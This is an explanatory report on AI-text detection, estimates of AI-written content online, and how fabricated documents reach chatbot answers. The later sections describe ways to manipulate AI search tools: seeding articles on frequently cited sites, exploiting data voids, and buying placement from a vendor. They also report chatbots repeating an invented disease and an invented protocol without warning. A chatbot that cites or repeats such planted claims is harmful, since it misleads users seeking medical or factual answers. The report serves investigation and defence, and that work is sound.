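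Testing many texts by one author also raises the chance of a false positive. If a detector has a 1% false positive rate and its errors are independent, testing 20 human-written posts has an 18% chance of producing at least one flag. A single flag in a long history of posts is therefore weak evidence that the author used AI.

### How well people do

Most people can't spot machine-written text, and they don't realize it. Russell and colleagues hired nine freelancers to judge news and magazine articles of up to 1,000 words, half written by people and half by language models. Four of them, who rarely used chatbots or never used them for writing, did little better than guessing: they caught 57% of the machine-written articles but also flagged about 52% of the human ones. Their average confidence was 4 out of 5.

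The other five readers often used chatbots for writing and editing. Without any training, they caught 93% of the AI-written articles and wrongly flagged 3% or 4% of the human-written ones. Their majority vote was wrong on one of 300 articles, which matched Pangram and beat every other detector in the study.

The experienced readers' explanations mentioned vocabulary most often, in 53% of cases. Readers without this experience tended to suspect any fancy word or neutral tone, while the experienced ones knew which words models overused at the time, such as "testament" and "crucial". They also noticed lists that always had three items, vague optimistic endings and quotations in which every speaker sounded alike. One reader watched for names, which models often reuse. Elena Vasquez is a common one, and Emily or Sarah appeared in 63% of the articles by GPT-4o and 70% of those by Claude.

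Individual readers were less dependable than the group. One of the five caught 93% of GPT-4o's paraphrased articles but none of o1-pro's when that model had instructions to avoid the usual signs. The reader took contractions and slang as proof of a human author. The study used models from 2024, so lists of telltale words from then are probably out of date. It didn't cover research papers or social media posts.

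Expert readers are a realistic option for a newsroom with one important document, but they are too expensive for a platform. At the study's rate of $2 per reader for each text, having five people read 10,000 articles would cost $100,000.

### Short posts

Many posts are only a sentence or two long, which gives a detector little text to analyze. Jabarian and Imas tested passages of under 50 words separately. OriginalityAI rejected some as too short. GPTZero missed 44% of the news passages by Claude Opus 4 and Pangram missed 22%, though these figures probably come from only nine passages. On the other kinds of text, Pangram missed at most 7% and GPTZero up to 20%.

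Machine text is even harder to detect when it imitates a particular person. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) used language models to analyze the past messages of real Reddit and Telegram users and then write replies in their place. The fake messages averaged 136 characters. The researchers measured how often a detector scored a random machine message higher than a random human one, a test on which guessing would get 50%. The detector Binoculars reached 67%. Classifiers trained on these imitations reached 97%, but fell to about 72% on posts by real AI-driven bots on Twitter.

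An investigator testing a viral post should therefore look for the longest text it contains or links to. The caption may be too short to judge, but a linked article or report is usually long enough.

### Edited and disguised text

A person who has a chatbot polish a draft may get the same flag as someone who has it write everything. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, asked Gemini to improve the prose of 642 published abstracts. The detectors Pangram and GPTZero had flagged none of the originals from 2013 to 2015. After the rewrite, Pangram flagged 64% of the abstracts from that period and GPTZero 38%. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures were 80% and 49%. These flags are not simply errors, because the prompt allowed more than grammar corrections and Gemini did change the wording, but human researchers had done the work and written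 the first version.

The problem may be worse in other languages. In *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025), the detector OriginalityAI wrongly flagged 8% of human articles before any editing. After the models Mistral or Gemma 3 lightly polished the articles, the detector flagged 88%.

Pangram has responded by dropping the yes-or-no verdict. According to The Decoder's *Pangram 3.0 AI text detector claims up to 99.98% accuracy*, it now uses four categories, from fully human to fully AI-generated with two levels of AI assistance in between, and analyzes each part of a long document separately. The middle categories are the hardest to get right. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports that AI-edited texts have no consistent overall style, although they do use certain words more often, such as "notably",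 which was 27 times as common in them as in human texts.

Desai and colleagues also asked models to judge separately who wrote the prose and who came up with the ideas. Fable 5.2 was right about the ideas 97% of the time in a sample of 860 documents. Knowing where the ideas came from is more useful to a reader of a suspected pseudo-expert document, but it doesn't show whether the claims are true. A person can invent a clinical trial without any help, and a detector would be correct to credit the idea to a human.

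People who want to avoid detection can use a "humanizer", a program that rewrites machine text to look human. The evidence on how well these programs work conflicts. Jabarian and Imas ran their machine texts through StealthGPT, after which GPTZero missed between 26% and 77% of them but Pangram never missed more than 5%. About a year later, Karr and colleagues used a different program, Undetectable AI, and both detectors missed at least 96% of the rewritten abstracts. No single miss rate applies to all humanized text, because the result depends on the program, its version and the detector. Karr's results also mean that an honest author who asks an AI for light editing is more likely to be flagged than a cheat who runs machine text through Undetectable AI.

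Humanizers can introduce errors into the text, which a fact-checker can also look for. In one of Jabarian and Imas's examples, StealthGPT rewrote an article about a bill the North Dakota Senate had voted down and attributed the outcome to "a recent court loss".

### Newer models

Classifiers can lose accuracy when a new model comes out. In the study by Russell and colleagues, GPTZero caught all 30 articles from GPT-4o but only 23 of 30 from o1-pro, even though no one had tried to disguise them. EditLens also did somewhat worse on text from a model that was not in its training data.

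Companies retrain their detectors, so the gap may close within months. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts and 200 by newer models, and neither detector made a mistake. With samples of that size, the true error rates could still be as high as about 1.5%. A published accuracy figure is useful only if it covers the current version of the detector and reasonably recent language models.

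A false date can mislead a chatbot used as a detector. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human-written because it mentioned a year before 2022. When it used this argument on machine-written prose with human ideas, its accuracy fell from 80% to 35%. Removing the dates from a backdated Zenodo paper before asking a chatbot about it is therefore a sensible precaution. The overall effect is probably small, since changing every year to 2026 in 190 dated documents changed at most four of Opus's verdicts on who wrote the prose.

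### The dispute over non-native writers

*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reprints the 2023 study that began this dispute. Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on essays written by non-native speakers for the TOEFL English test. The detectors wrongly flagged more than half of these essays as machine-written, but almost none of the essays by American eighth-graders. The likely reason is that people writing in a second language often use a smaller range of common words, which lowers perplexity. When the researchers had ChatGPT make the word choices sound more native, the detectors flagged fewer of the essays.

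Turnitin, however, replied that its own detector showed a significant gap between English learners and native English writers only for texts under 300 words. Hans and colleagues reported that the Binoculars detector correctly classified 99.7% of essays by English learners, both before and after grammar correction.

The study by Park and colleagues helps explain the disagreement. It covers 135,389 documents, each in the author's original version and a version revised by a professional editor. On the original versions written before ChatGPT, the false positive rate ranged from 0.0% for Binoculars to 100% for one of the simple predictability scores. Human editing raised one detector's rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%. The bias therefore depends on the detector, and the claim that "AI detectors discriminate against non-native writers" is too broad. The study did not include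 Pangram or GPTZero, and one of its authors works for the editing company that supplied the documents.

Detectors may still flag some groups of writers more often than others. Pangram flagged 27% of the recent theology abstracts in Karr's sample but 2% of those in chemistry. The data can't show whether this is because theologians use chatbots more or because their prose contains more of the long academic words that go with high scores.

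### What a flag justifies

At 586 words, the Reddit post was long enough for a good detector, so Pangram's flag is fairly strong evidence that a language model wrote or reworked the text. The chatbots' assessments were weaker evidence in January 2026 than they would be now. A detector's record on similar text is a better guide than the number of tools that agree with it (here, five against two), because detectors tend to react to the same features and can be wrong together.

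News reports can make detector results look more consistent than they were. The opening of Engadget's *Viral Reddit post critical of food delivery apps may have been AI-generated* mentions the detectors that flagged the post but not the two that classified it as human-written.

A real engineer could have used AI to disguise his style, so even a correct flag could not have settled whether the story was true. At most, it gave reporters a reason to ask for the kind of evidence that exposed the hoax.

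A flag from a detector is a good reason to check the document's author, references and main claim more closely. If the author is known, Karr and colleagues recommend asking for drafts, revision history and an explanation of the work. A person who did the research can usually explain it, even if software polished the wording. Before uploading a confidential document, a reporter should find out what the detector company does with the text.

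Those checks are still needed when a detector doesn't flag a text, because even a perfect detector would only show whether a machine wrote it. It would pass a false cancer cure that a freelancer wrote for a content farm in 2012, and it would correctly flag a paper that Claude wrote about a theorem it had proved.

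## Estimating how much there is and how far it spreads

Researchers also run detectors on millions of texts at once, to estimate how much machine-written text is online. It is easy to confuse three quantities here:

- the share of posts that are machine-written;
- the share that are false, or that claim an authority they lack;
- the share of what people actually see.

Suppose 20 of 100 posts are machine-written and get 50 views each, while the other 80 get 500 views each. Machine-written posts then make up 20% of the posts but only 2.4% of the views. If one of them instead gets a million views, their share of the views rises to 96%. Neither the share of posts nor the share of views measures how many of the posts are false.

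### Correcting a raw count

A detector's raw count is too high to the extent that it flags human texts, and too low to the extent that it misses machine-written ones. As before, *p* is the true share of machine-written texts, *s* the share of them that the detector catches (its sensitivity) and *f* its false positive rate. The share of texts that it flags, *F*, is then

*F* = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*), so *p* = (*F* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

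Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan-Gladen correction and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

If a detector flags 20% of posts and catches 90% of the machine-written ones, the true share of machine-written posts depends on its false positive rate. With a 1% false positive rate, the true share is 21.3%, slightly more than the share flagged. With a 10% rate, it is only 12.5%, and about 44% of the flagged posts are by people.

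The estimate is only as accurate as the error rates used to calculate it. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Open Pangram, a free version of the Pangram detector, had a false positive rate of 1% on benchmark texts, but 4.5% on pre-2022 web pages in English only and 28.5% on those that mixed English with another language. The false positives clustered on particular websites, so page templates may have triggered them. Measured sensitivity also varied with the test texts. It was about 90% when they included texts like those in the detector's training data and 72.5% when they didn't. Using the higher figure would have made the final estimate about a fifth too low.

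Posts published on the same platform before ChatGPT's release are a better guide to the false positive rate, since nobody could have used ChatGPT to write them. *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) reports results from the same detector on LinkedIn posts. The detector put 23.16% of posts from 2025 and 2026 in its highest class, "AI-generated", but also 6.56% of posts from before ChatGPT. With 6.56% as the false positive rate, the corrected share for 2025 and 2026 is 19.9% if the detector catches 90% of machine-written posts, and 25.2% if it catches 72.5%.

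### The open web

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* has the most carefully corrected estimate for the web as a whole. Using 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, it estimates that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. That share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. The share was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. It was 29.5% for commercial (.com) sites and about 6% for American government and university sites.

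Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI* (2026) used the same archive and detector but gives a much lower figure, 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. Pew did not correct its count for detector errors, but doing so at 72.5% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate would raise it only to 12.6%. The other study left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text, about 42% of the total, and used a different cutoff for the detector's score. These choices probably explain much of the remaining gap, but neither study tests that.

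Estimates also depend on the age of the pages. In Pew Research Center's July sample, 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release showed signs of AI writing. Pew notes that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and those may not be typical. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) also reports roughly 35%, for websites that were new in the first half of 2025. Neither figure supports the claim that a third of the web is AI-written, because both describe newer pages.

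For comparison, *SlopShape* (2026) cites estimates of about 9% for new American newspaper articles, up to 24% for corporate press releases and more than 5% for new English Wikipedia articles.

### Social platforms

Web archives miss most social media, which often requires a login, so researchers have to study each platform separately. *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already* (2024) covers Medium, Quora and Reddit up to 2024. More recent figures come from Pangram, whose browser extension checks posts as its users scroll past them. The table gives Pangram's figures, as The Decoder reports them, for the share of posts from April to June 2026 that were fully AI-generated.

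| Platform | Flagged in 2024 | 50–250 words, 2026 | Over 250 words, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | – | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | about 40% | 28% | 31% |
| Quora | about 40% | – | – |
| X | – | 9% | 29% |
| Substack | – | 12% | 10% |
| Reddit | about 2.5% | 3% | 13% |

The 2024 and 2026 columns come from different detectors and samples, so the lower figure for Medium doesn't show that AI writing declined there.

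The correction matters most where the detector flags a small share of posts. In the 2024 study, the detector had a false positive rate of 1.70% on Reddit. If it caught 90% of AI-written posts, about 0.9% of Reddit posts were AI-written, and most of the flags there were probably false. The same correction raises Medium's share slightly, to about 43%.

*Machines in the Crowd* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) also found little machine-written text on Reddit. The researchers examined 51 communities from 2022 to 2024 and counted a comment as machine-written only if it was fairly long and the detector was at least 99% confident. The share peaked at 8.46% in a forum for teenagers in February 2023 and never exceeded 1.28% in the main politics forum. This strict rule misses many machine-written comments, so these figures are closer to a minimum. The machine-written comments got about as many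 votes as the human ones.

Pangram's extension has one advantage over the other methods, because it records posts that appeared on somebody's screen. But its data come only from people who installed an AI detector in Chrome and, according to *LinkedIn and X are full of AI spam* (Buchmann, 2026), chose to share their statistics. These people may spend more time on LinkedIn than most, and may follow different accounts. Collecting more than a million posts doesn't correct for that. Pangram's five platforms also don't include Facebook, where many of the pages traced earlier operate.

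404 Media reports that Pangram found original posts on LinkedIn and Reddit were far more likely to be AI-generated than the comments under them. An overall rate for a platform therefore depends on the proportion of comments in the sample.

### Whether more AI text means more false text

Dolezal and colleagues tested whether false claims become more common on new websites as the amount of AI text grows. They sampled new websites for each month from August 2022 to May 2025, used GPT-4o mini to extract factual claims, and paid 50 people to check the claims against reliable sources. Months with more AI text did not have a significantly higher share of refuted claims, though most of the American adults they surveyed believed that more AI text means more false claims.

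This result is weaker than it sounds. Each checker looked at claims from five articles, which comes to fewer than eight articles a month, so the study could easily have missed a moderate rise in errors. It also counted only claims that the checkers could refute. An invented clinical trial that nobody can find would probably be marked "not enough evidence" and so not be counted. The study is a good reason not to assume that machine-written text is false, but it can't rule out that AI has made the web less accurate.

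Studies of suspicious pages can make false or unsupported posts seem more common than they are. Lavigne and colleagues found that more than half of the posts they checked were false or unsupported, but they had chosen pages that looked like part of a spam network, so that share doesn't apply to Facebook as a whole.

### Misleading posts on X

Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, studied posts on X that were already known to be misleading. X users can attach a Community Note to a post to correct it or add context, and the note appears publicly only if people with differing views rate it as helpful. The researchers collected 91,452 posts that had received such notes between January 2023 and January 2025, then used GPT-4 Turbo to identify notes that described AI-generated content. It found them on 4,577 posts, or about 5%.

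That 5% is the share of misleading posts that were AI-generated. Estimating the share of AI-generated posts that were misleading would also require a sample of harmless AI posts.

About 93% of the AI-generated posts contained an image or a video, so the study provides little evidence about text. A note is likely to mention AI if the post shows a fake photograph. A note on a false medical claim written by ChatGPT will usually explain the error instead, so the post would count as ordinary misinformation. This may partly explain why only 2.27% of the AI-generated posts were about health, compared with 9.40% of the others. Entertainment made up 30.4% of the AI-generated posts and 16.6% of the others.

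AI-generated misleading posts had about 11% more reposts, 34% more likes and 10% more views than other misleading posts, after the researchers accounted for media type, account size, account age and month. The comparison covers only posts that attracted a helpful note, so it leaves out the many that few people saw.

The evidence on account size is contradictory. According to the paper's summary, AI-generated posts were more likely to come from smaller accounts, but their average follower count was higher than that of other posts (950,660 against 585,671). A few very large accounts could have raised the average while most were small, but the average alone doesn't show that.

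The paper also describes AI-generated posts as slightly less believable and less harmful. These ratings came from GPT-4 Turbo, which was given a sample of 3,000 posts and told that all of them were misleading. It rated 66% of the AI-generated posts and 62% of the others as low in harm. For believability, it put 32% of the AI-generated posts in the lowest category, against 30% of the others, but also put 45% in the highest, against 42%. The differences are small, and ratings from a model given that prompt are not much evidence of how readers would react.

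Even the 5% estimate is uncertain. Three research assistants looked at 400 of the posts and thought AI had been involved in 75% of those the model classified as AI-generated and in 22% of the rest. If they were right, the true share would be about 25%. But they often disagreed with one another, so their judgments aren't a reliable standard either.

### Engagement on LinkedIn

The LinkedIn study by Wu and colleagues, published in November 2026, tested whether AI-written posts get more engagement. It covers 995,629 public posts of at least 50 words by 420,288 authors, from June 2025 to February 2026. A detector gave each post a score from 0 (human-written) to 1 (AI-generated).

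Well-known people get more reactions whatever they write, so the researchers compared each post with others by the same author, using the 106,968 authors with two or more posts. A post that scored 0.1 higher than its author's others received 1.5% more reactions and comments combined. The effect is small, since a typical post gets about 76 reactions and comments, and a score 0.2 higher would bring roughly two more.

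Higher-scoring posts also differed in other ways. Wu and colleagues found that ten features, including length, links, emoji, hashtags and requests for comments, together accounted for 92.4% of the association. Length accounted for 59.9% and links for 34.0%. A post twice as long as the author's others had 24% more engagement, while a post with a link had 17% less. Closing questions and direct requests to comment, share or follow together accounted for only 4.8%, mainly because few posts contained a direct request.

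These results don't prove that AI caused the extra engagement. Comparing posts by the same author removes differences between authors, such as fame, but an author may use AI for the posts that matter most to them and also put more thought into those. The 92.4% doesn't show how AI might affect engagement either, because AI may have made the posts longer, or people may have used it when they had more to say. LinkedIn may also show posts with links to fewer people, which would lower their engagement whoever wrote them.

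The score is also a problem because the detector classed only 41.9% of the posts from before ChatGPT as "human-written". It must therefore respond partly to a style that people already used on LinkedIn, which may account for some of the association.

The researchers also followed 44,936 authors over time. Those whose AI scores rose by at least 0.1 got 5.6% more engagement per post in the second half of their posting period, and those whose scores fell by at least that much got 6.4% less. AI may have caused the difference, but the authors whose scores rose also posted 10.7% more often, so they may have begun to take LinkedIn more seriously and changed several habits at once.

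Whatever the cause, someone running an engagement-driven page has little reason to avoid AI. Two of the associated features matter especially for pseudo-expert documents. A post that scored 0.1 higher was 11.9% less likely to include a link, which gives readers one less way to check it. Posts that asked for comments received about 60% more of them, and the fake doctor who told viewers to comment "NATURAL" was using the same technique.

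### From posts to views

Wu and colleagues had no data on views or shares, and their engagement figures don't measure reach because many people read a post without reacting to it. Their sample also overrepresents posts that did well, because it includes posts that the sampled authors had commented on or reacted to, as well as posts they wrote themselves.

For the open web, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* uses links as a rough substitute for views. It ranks websites by PageRank, which estimates how often someone clicking links at random would land on each site. Over the whole study period, the highest-ranked sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, had 4.2% of the pages but would get 30.2% of these random visits. They also had the least AI text, 11.6% in August 2026, compared with 27.5% for the lowest-ranked sites. People who mostly visit well-known sites therefore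 probably see a smaller share of AI text than the overall 24%. But a link from Facebook can send thousands of readers to a site that hardly any other website links to, and PageRank wouldn't count them.

Traffic counts don't easily solve this problem, because many of a website's visits may come from bots. Bots made 61.9% of requests on one day in August 2026, according to figures from the internet company Cloudflare cited by Fortune (2026).

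### What a count of pseudo-expert documents would need

We have not yet found a study that counts pseudo-expert documents separately. Counts of machine-written text include work by honest authors who used a chatbot to polish their English, and leave out forgeries that people wrote themselves. Counts of misleading posts include jokes and fake celebrity photographs. The previously traced networks published hundreds of thousands of posts, but most were gossip or political stories.

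A proper count would start with a definition that different people apply in the same way. Getting that agreement would be hard, since the assistants in the X study often disagreed about a simpler question. The sample would have to be random and include images, attached files and linked articles, because the expert material is often not in the post itself. Someone would then have to check the authors, institutions and references, which a detector can't do.

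The main statistical difficulty is that such documents are probably rare. Suppose that one post in 1,000 contains or links to one. A random sample of 10,000 posts would include about ten, and from that count the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%. Sampling in two stages would be more efficient. Software could first search a million posts for features of expert documents, such as credentials, reference lists or report covers. If it kept 20,000 posts and these included 90% of the pseudo-expert documents, a random sample of 1,000 of the kept posts would include about 45. Checking those 1,000 posts at an hour each would take one person roughly six months. The researchers would also have to check some of the discarded posts to estimate how many documents the software had missed.

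Researchers need the number of views for each post to measure how far the documents spread, and only the platform has complete records of those. Drolsbach and Pröllochs got view counts through X's program for researchers, while Wu and colleagues used a commercial data provider that had none. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, which many researchers and reporters had used to follow public Facebook posts. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, includes view counts but is open only to approved researchers. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request internal data from the largest platforms to study risks to society, and counting false medical advice would fit that purpose.

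The platform would also have to supply deleted posts, whether it or the poster removed them. Otherwise the count would leave out documents that someone had already exposed, including some of the most widely read.

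## Following a document into search engines and chatbots

Deleting a post does not delete the document it linked to. A paper on Zenodo or an article on a content farm's website stays online, where it can reach people who never saw the post. It usually gets to them like this:

1. Someone deposits the document in a repository or publishes it on a website.
2. A search engine's crawler, a program that follows links and copies pages, finds the document and adds it to an index.
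3. A person asks a chatbot a question, and the chatbot's search tool picks the document from that index.
4. The chatbot writes an answer that repeats the claim, with or without a link.

Most of the warning signs disappear when a chatbot uses the document in an answer. The answer doesn't show the supplement shop, the page's former names or the reference list full of nonexistent papers. Someone looking at ordinary search results can notice that the only sources are a blog and an unfamiliar website, but a chatbot turns those sources into a paragraph that reads like any other. *GEOHunter* (2026), a study of a network that places articles for chatbots to find, points out that a document can reach a chatbot's answers without any person reading it first.

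### Web search and training

A claim can get into a chatbot's answer through retrieval or through training. In retrieval, the chatbot searches the web after someone asks a question. Software turns the question into search queries, fetches pages, ranks them and passes extracts to the language model, which writes an answer from them. Because this doesn't change the model, a new page can affect answers within hours, and it stops affecting them once the search tool can no longer find the page or a stored copy.

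During training, the model learns from an enormous collection of pages before anyone asks the question. A new page usually takes months to influence a released model this way. A claim on a few obscure pages may leave little trace, but anything the model has learned remains after the pages are gone.

People often confuse what a chatbot finds through web search with what it learned in training. In early 2026 a journalist got ChatGPT and Google's AI tools to tell users that he was exceptionally good at eating hot dogs. The security expert Bruce Schneier discussed the stunt in *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026), though it probably worked through web search rather than training. A search tool can find a correction within days, but a trained model keeps what it has learned until the company updates it.

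### Fake papers in Google Scholar

Haider, Söderström and colleagues (2024) were among the first to map where machine-written papers end up. For *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar*, they searched Google Scholar for "as of my last knowledge update" and "I don't have access to real-time data", two phrases that ChatGPT often produced at the time. An author who leaves such a phrase in a paper has probably pasted in a chatbot's answer without rereading it.

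The search returned 227 papers. The researchers read them and excluded 88 whose use of AI was declared or legitimate, which left 139. Of these, 89 were in journals that the main scholarly databases don't list and 19 were in journals that they do. The rest were student papers and working papers.

About 57% of the 139 papers were on computing (32 papers), the environment (27) or health (20), subjects that the researchers considered relevant to policy and open to manipulation. Without computing, the share falls to 34%.

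The researchers then searched Google for the exact title of each paper. The 20 health papers turned up at 46 web addresses and the 27 environmental papers at 56, most often on ResearchGate, with a few on Twitter. A journal that retracts one of these papers can't remove the other copies. They also appear alongside reviewed research in Google Scholar, which has no way to filter for peer review.

This method finds only the most careless authors, so it can't show how common such papers are. It would find even fewer today, since current chatbots can search the web and so seldom apologize for lacking recent information. Some of the 139 may also be real studies whose authors used ChatGPT for the wording without saying so.

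Signs of AI writing have since become too common to single out a suspicious paper. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed such signs. Later investigators have looked for details they can check against a record, such as the false dates on Zenodo papers by ghost authors. Topaz's audit of references found about 20 times as many papers as the phrase search did.

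### Bixonimania

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania. Its supposed symptoms were sore eyes and discolored eyelids, caused by blue light from screens. Her team published two blog posts about it on Medium and two papers on a preprint server.

The papers contained obvious jokes. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser", and his listed university and its city do not exist. One paper included the sentence "This entire paper is made up." The acknowledgments included thanks to colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and part of the funding was attributed to the Sideshow Bob Foundation.

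The abstract of the second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), looks much more like ordinary research. It describes a randomized trial that assigned 50 people to either a control group or 12 hours of blue light a day for four weeks. The title ends with "r-BS design", which a hurried reader could take for jargon. The abstract also gives the blue light's wavelength as 500–700 nanometers, which is green to red. A person or search tool that used only the abstract would have missed most of the jokes.

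Chatbots soon presented the disease as real. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* repeats several of their answers from a report in *Nature*. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. Some answers were responses to questions that named the disease, but others were responses to questions about eyelid color and blue light.

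In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says that when she described only the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania after she ruled those out and mentioned spending a lot of time in front of a screen. The chatbots could therefore suggest it to someone who had never heard of it, but only after a fairly long conversation.

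She designed the experiment to show students how text from the web gets into a model's training data. The timing suggests the first answers came from web search instead. The first blog post appeared in March 2024 and chatbots were repeating the claim in April, too soon for a company to have collected the post, trained a model on it and released the model. Answers from 2025 could have come from either source.

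Human researchers made the same mistake. A paper in the medical journal *Cureus* cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Search tools could then find the disease in a peer-reviewed article too. The newsletter aicentral reports that *Cureus* retracted the paper after *Nature* asked about it.

The experiment shows that this route exists, but not how often people get such answers. The published accounts don't give the number of questions the team asked or the share of answers that mentioned the disease. A thread that went viral in May 2026 claimed that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania, but according to aicentral, that number is OpenAI's estimate of how many health questions ChatGPT gets in a day.

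### The Cactus Gravity Protocol

*AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes an October 2026 study in which four English-language AI search tools cited an invented concept within a week, though the researchers' other topics mostly went uncited. The paper, *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026), also covers six Chinese tools and reports a further test in which nearly all the invented topics were cited.

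The concept, the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", had supposedly reduced cavitation (bubble formation) in spacecraft fuel tanks by 94.7%. Its supposed source was a numbered white paper from an institute that doesn't exist. The researchers had ChatGPT draft articles about it, edited them and gave each at least three signs of authority, such as statistics, expert quotations or outside references. They posted the articles on nine sites where ordinary users can publish, including Medium and YouTube, and then asked ten search tools the same questions every day.

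Eight of the ten tools cited the articles within seven days. The table covers each tool's answers from the day it first cited an article.

| Search tool | Answers citing a planted article | Answers repeating an invented detail |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 94% | 53% |
| Doubao | 86% | 66% |
| Kimi | 65% | 50% |
| Wenxin | 64% | 48% |
| Google AI | 45% | 6% |
| Perplexity | 37% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 35% | 10% |
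| Yuanbao (only 5 answers) | 100% | 0% |

Qwen and DeepSeek never cited the articles that week. A citation doesn't mean the answer presented the claim as true. Perplexity cited the articles without repeating any of the invented details, and the study didn't record whether the answers expressed doubt.

The other two topics in this test, the opinion that AI will replace junior programmers within five years and an invented ergonomic keyboard, each reached only three of the ten tools. The researchers then tried ten more invented topics, including a snack shop, a television show and a theme park, with three posts for each. Nine of the ten appeared in at least one tool's answers, and 32% of all answers cited one of the posts. So "mostly failed" describes the first test accurately, but not the study as a whole.

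### Why some documents get through

The site that hosts a document strongly affects whether search tools pick it up. Liu and colleagues wrote a matched pair of articles about each of five little-known travel destinations. They posted one article from each pair on a site the search tools often cite and the other on a site the tools rarely or never cite. The article on the often-cited site appeared first all five times. On the most successful of the rarely cited sites, it took 20 articles before any tool picked one up, and 40 articles on a self-hosted WordPress site got no citations within a week.

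Anyone can post on many of the preferred sites. Google AI and Grok cited Reddit most, and Perplexity cited YouTube most. A post on a social platform can therefore be the source of an answer as well as advertise a document. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes Cornell University research in which as few as 13 words of user-written text were often enough to manipulate the AI agents behind such tools.

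A document also has a better chance if little else exists on its subject, a gap researchers call a data void. Nobody had written about the Cactus Gravity Protocol before, but a document on the future of programmers competes with many others, and an invented keyboard competes with real ones when someone asks which to buy. Liu and colleagues caution that their topics differed in other ways too, so they can't isolate the effect of competition. Of their ten extra topics, only an aroma storage box failed, apparently because the search tools misread its name.

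Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, tested data voids more directly. They invented 56 claims, put up one web page for each and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. Of the 504 answers, 31% included the page's content or a link to it. The rate was 56% for pages on a website more than six years old and 29% for pages on new sites that the researchers had submitted to Google. Pages on similar new sites that they had not submitted never appeared. Zenodo is an established site that search engines already crawl, so a fake paper there probably starts with an advantage, though neither study tested this.

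Guerra and colleagues found no clear benefit from adding statistics, citations and an early summary to a page, but only ten of their pages lacked these features, too few to rule out a small effect. Claims attached to recent news did best. Conspiracy theories did worst, perhaps because the wording of the questions made the chatbots more cautious.

Of the 149 answers that used a planted page's content, 73% gave no warning about it. Such answers included a warning more often when the researchers' question expressed doubt (41%) than when it was neutral (16%). But the planted page appeared about as often with skeptical questions as with neutral ones (28% against 31%), so people who ask skeptically still need to open the source.

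Anyone can also pay for this service. Liu and colleagues gave a Chinese vendor $14 to promote a made-up research technique. Within 28 minutes the vendor had published 13 posts on five sites, and within another hour Doubao cited one and repeated its invented details. A single purchase doesn't show how reliable such vendors are, but a supplement seller could easily afford the price.

### Checking whether a claim has entered these systems

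An investigator can test this with a browser and a few chatbot accounts.

1. Choose something that appears only in the document, such as its exact title, an invented name or an unusual number. Search for it in quotation marks on Google and Google Scholar, and save each address with its date.

2. Ask several chatbots about the claim with web search on, starting a new conversation each time. Use one short, neutral question that names the claim and another that describes the situation without naming it, as a patient might. Extra keywords from the document can make it more likely to appear, so they give a poor idea of what ordinary users see.

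3. Repeat the questions over several days. Across the first test by Liu and colleagues, 17.5% of answers cited a planted article. At that rate, a single question would miss it more than 80% of the time. Ten questions would all miss it about 15% of the time if the answers were independent, which answers from one tool are not.

4. Record what happened to the document. Guerra and colleagues distinguish answers that use its content without a link, cite it with a link, list the link alone or leave it out. It is also worth noting any warning, the wording of the question, the date and the model.

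5. Open the cited pages. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, reports that about one in nine claims in Google's summaries lacked support in the source cited for it. A chatbot may therefore have added something that the document never claimed.

6. Check whether the sources are independent. Search Engine Journal describes an AI answer about a Google update in September 2025 that never took place. The article's theory is that one AI-written page invents such an update and other automated sites copy it, so several links may all lead back to a single mistake.

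7. Turn web search off and ask again. If the chatbot still supplies an invented detail that was not in the question, the model may have learned it in training. A vague answer proves little, since a model can guess from a name like "bixonimania" that it refers to an illness.

A clean result applies only to the questions tested and the days they were tested. A chatbot's answers can change when the company updates its model or search index, so an important claim is worth checking again after a few weeks.

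### What removal and correction achieve

Removing the document helps, but not always immediately. Liu and colleagues deleted their articles after 11 days and kept asking questions for four more days. Citations fell overall, but on the last day Doubao was still citing the deleted articles about the Cactus Gravity Protocol, probably from stored copies or an outdated index. The study was too short to show how long such citations last.

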